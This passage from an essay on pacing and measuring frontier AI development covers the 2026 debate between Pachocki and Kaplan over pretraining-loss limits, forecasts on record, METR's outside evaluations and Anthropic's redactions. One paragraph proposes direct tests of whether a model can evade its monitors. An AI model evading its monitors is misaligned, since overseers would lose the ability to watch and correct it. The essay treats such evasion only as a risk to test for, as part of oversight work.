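The laboratories have not replied to Mowshowitz point by point, but in late 2026 they argued in public about what to measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before it is trained by reward. Companies would stop at each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the process.

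Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-discoverer of scaling laws, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's main evidence, which is that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

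As a warning sign, loss would therefore have missed reasoning models, the largest jump of 2024. It would have flagged GPT-4.5, which was better than GPT-4o but well behind o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could get around a limit on loss, because a model can predict some kinds of text poorly and still be extremely capable.

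Pretraining loss did give a warning in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February and at a rate of 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Seven months after the acceleration began, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The data cover only 13 models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a suspicion that the acceleration is partly an artifact, though he doubts it. Even a reliable measurement of the acceleration would not have given anyone reason to expect a theorem about fluids. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

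Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training (such as the Epoch index), direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover what loss leaves out. They only partly address Mowshowitz's objection, because a combined score can rise smoothly while one crucial weakness disappears. The direct tests address it better, as long as the companies specify beforehand what result counts as failing.

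### Registering forecasts, admitting outsiders and reporting sooner

**Forecasts on record.** Hindsight can't change a forecast written down before training. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score shows that such forecasts are possible for a narrow test. Public forecasts also make errors easy to spot quickly, and Cotra could see after seven weeks that hers was too low. There is less evidence that forecasters then improve. Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH were much better in 2022 than in 2021, but Cotra had underestimated AI before, as her essay's title acknowledges. Companies could learn more by recording which abilities they expect a new model to lack, because surprises about those abilities are the ones that matter.

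**Outside testers** have the best evidence behind them. Independent groups corrected Microsoft's translation claim within months because Microsoft had released its data, and Epoch AI's test of the released o3 gave a much lower FrontierMath score than OpenAI had announced for an unreleased version. But testers need time. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

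Warning signs also depend on who has access. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. By September 23, based partly on information from Anthropic, METR had judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. That judgment became public on November 9, almost seven weeks later, so the warning came in time for Anthropic but not for anyone else.

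With deeper access to Anthropic, METR reached a bolder conclusion but could show readers less of its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw much more that fall, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, which is better than silence, but other researchers can't check its reasoning as they checked Microsoft's.

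The case for **prompt reporting** rests mostly on the time lost to past delays. GPT-4 existed for about seven months before its release, and OpenAI's loss curve had been bending for nine months before outsiders saw it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators a permanent place in the company, where they would report incidents and have access similar to that of its own risk staff. The plan is too new to have a track record.

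Reporting results can also help a company's competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood, and Anthropic said its redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. Evaluators inside a company can see such results without passing them to its rivals, but outside forecasters would still be relying on old scores. They were doing so in the spring of 2026, when the longest published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and a model with a horizon twice as long was already running.
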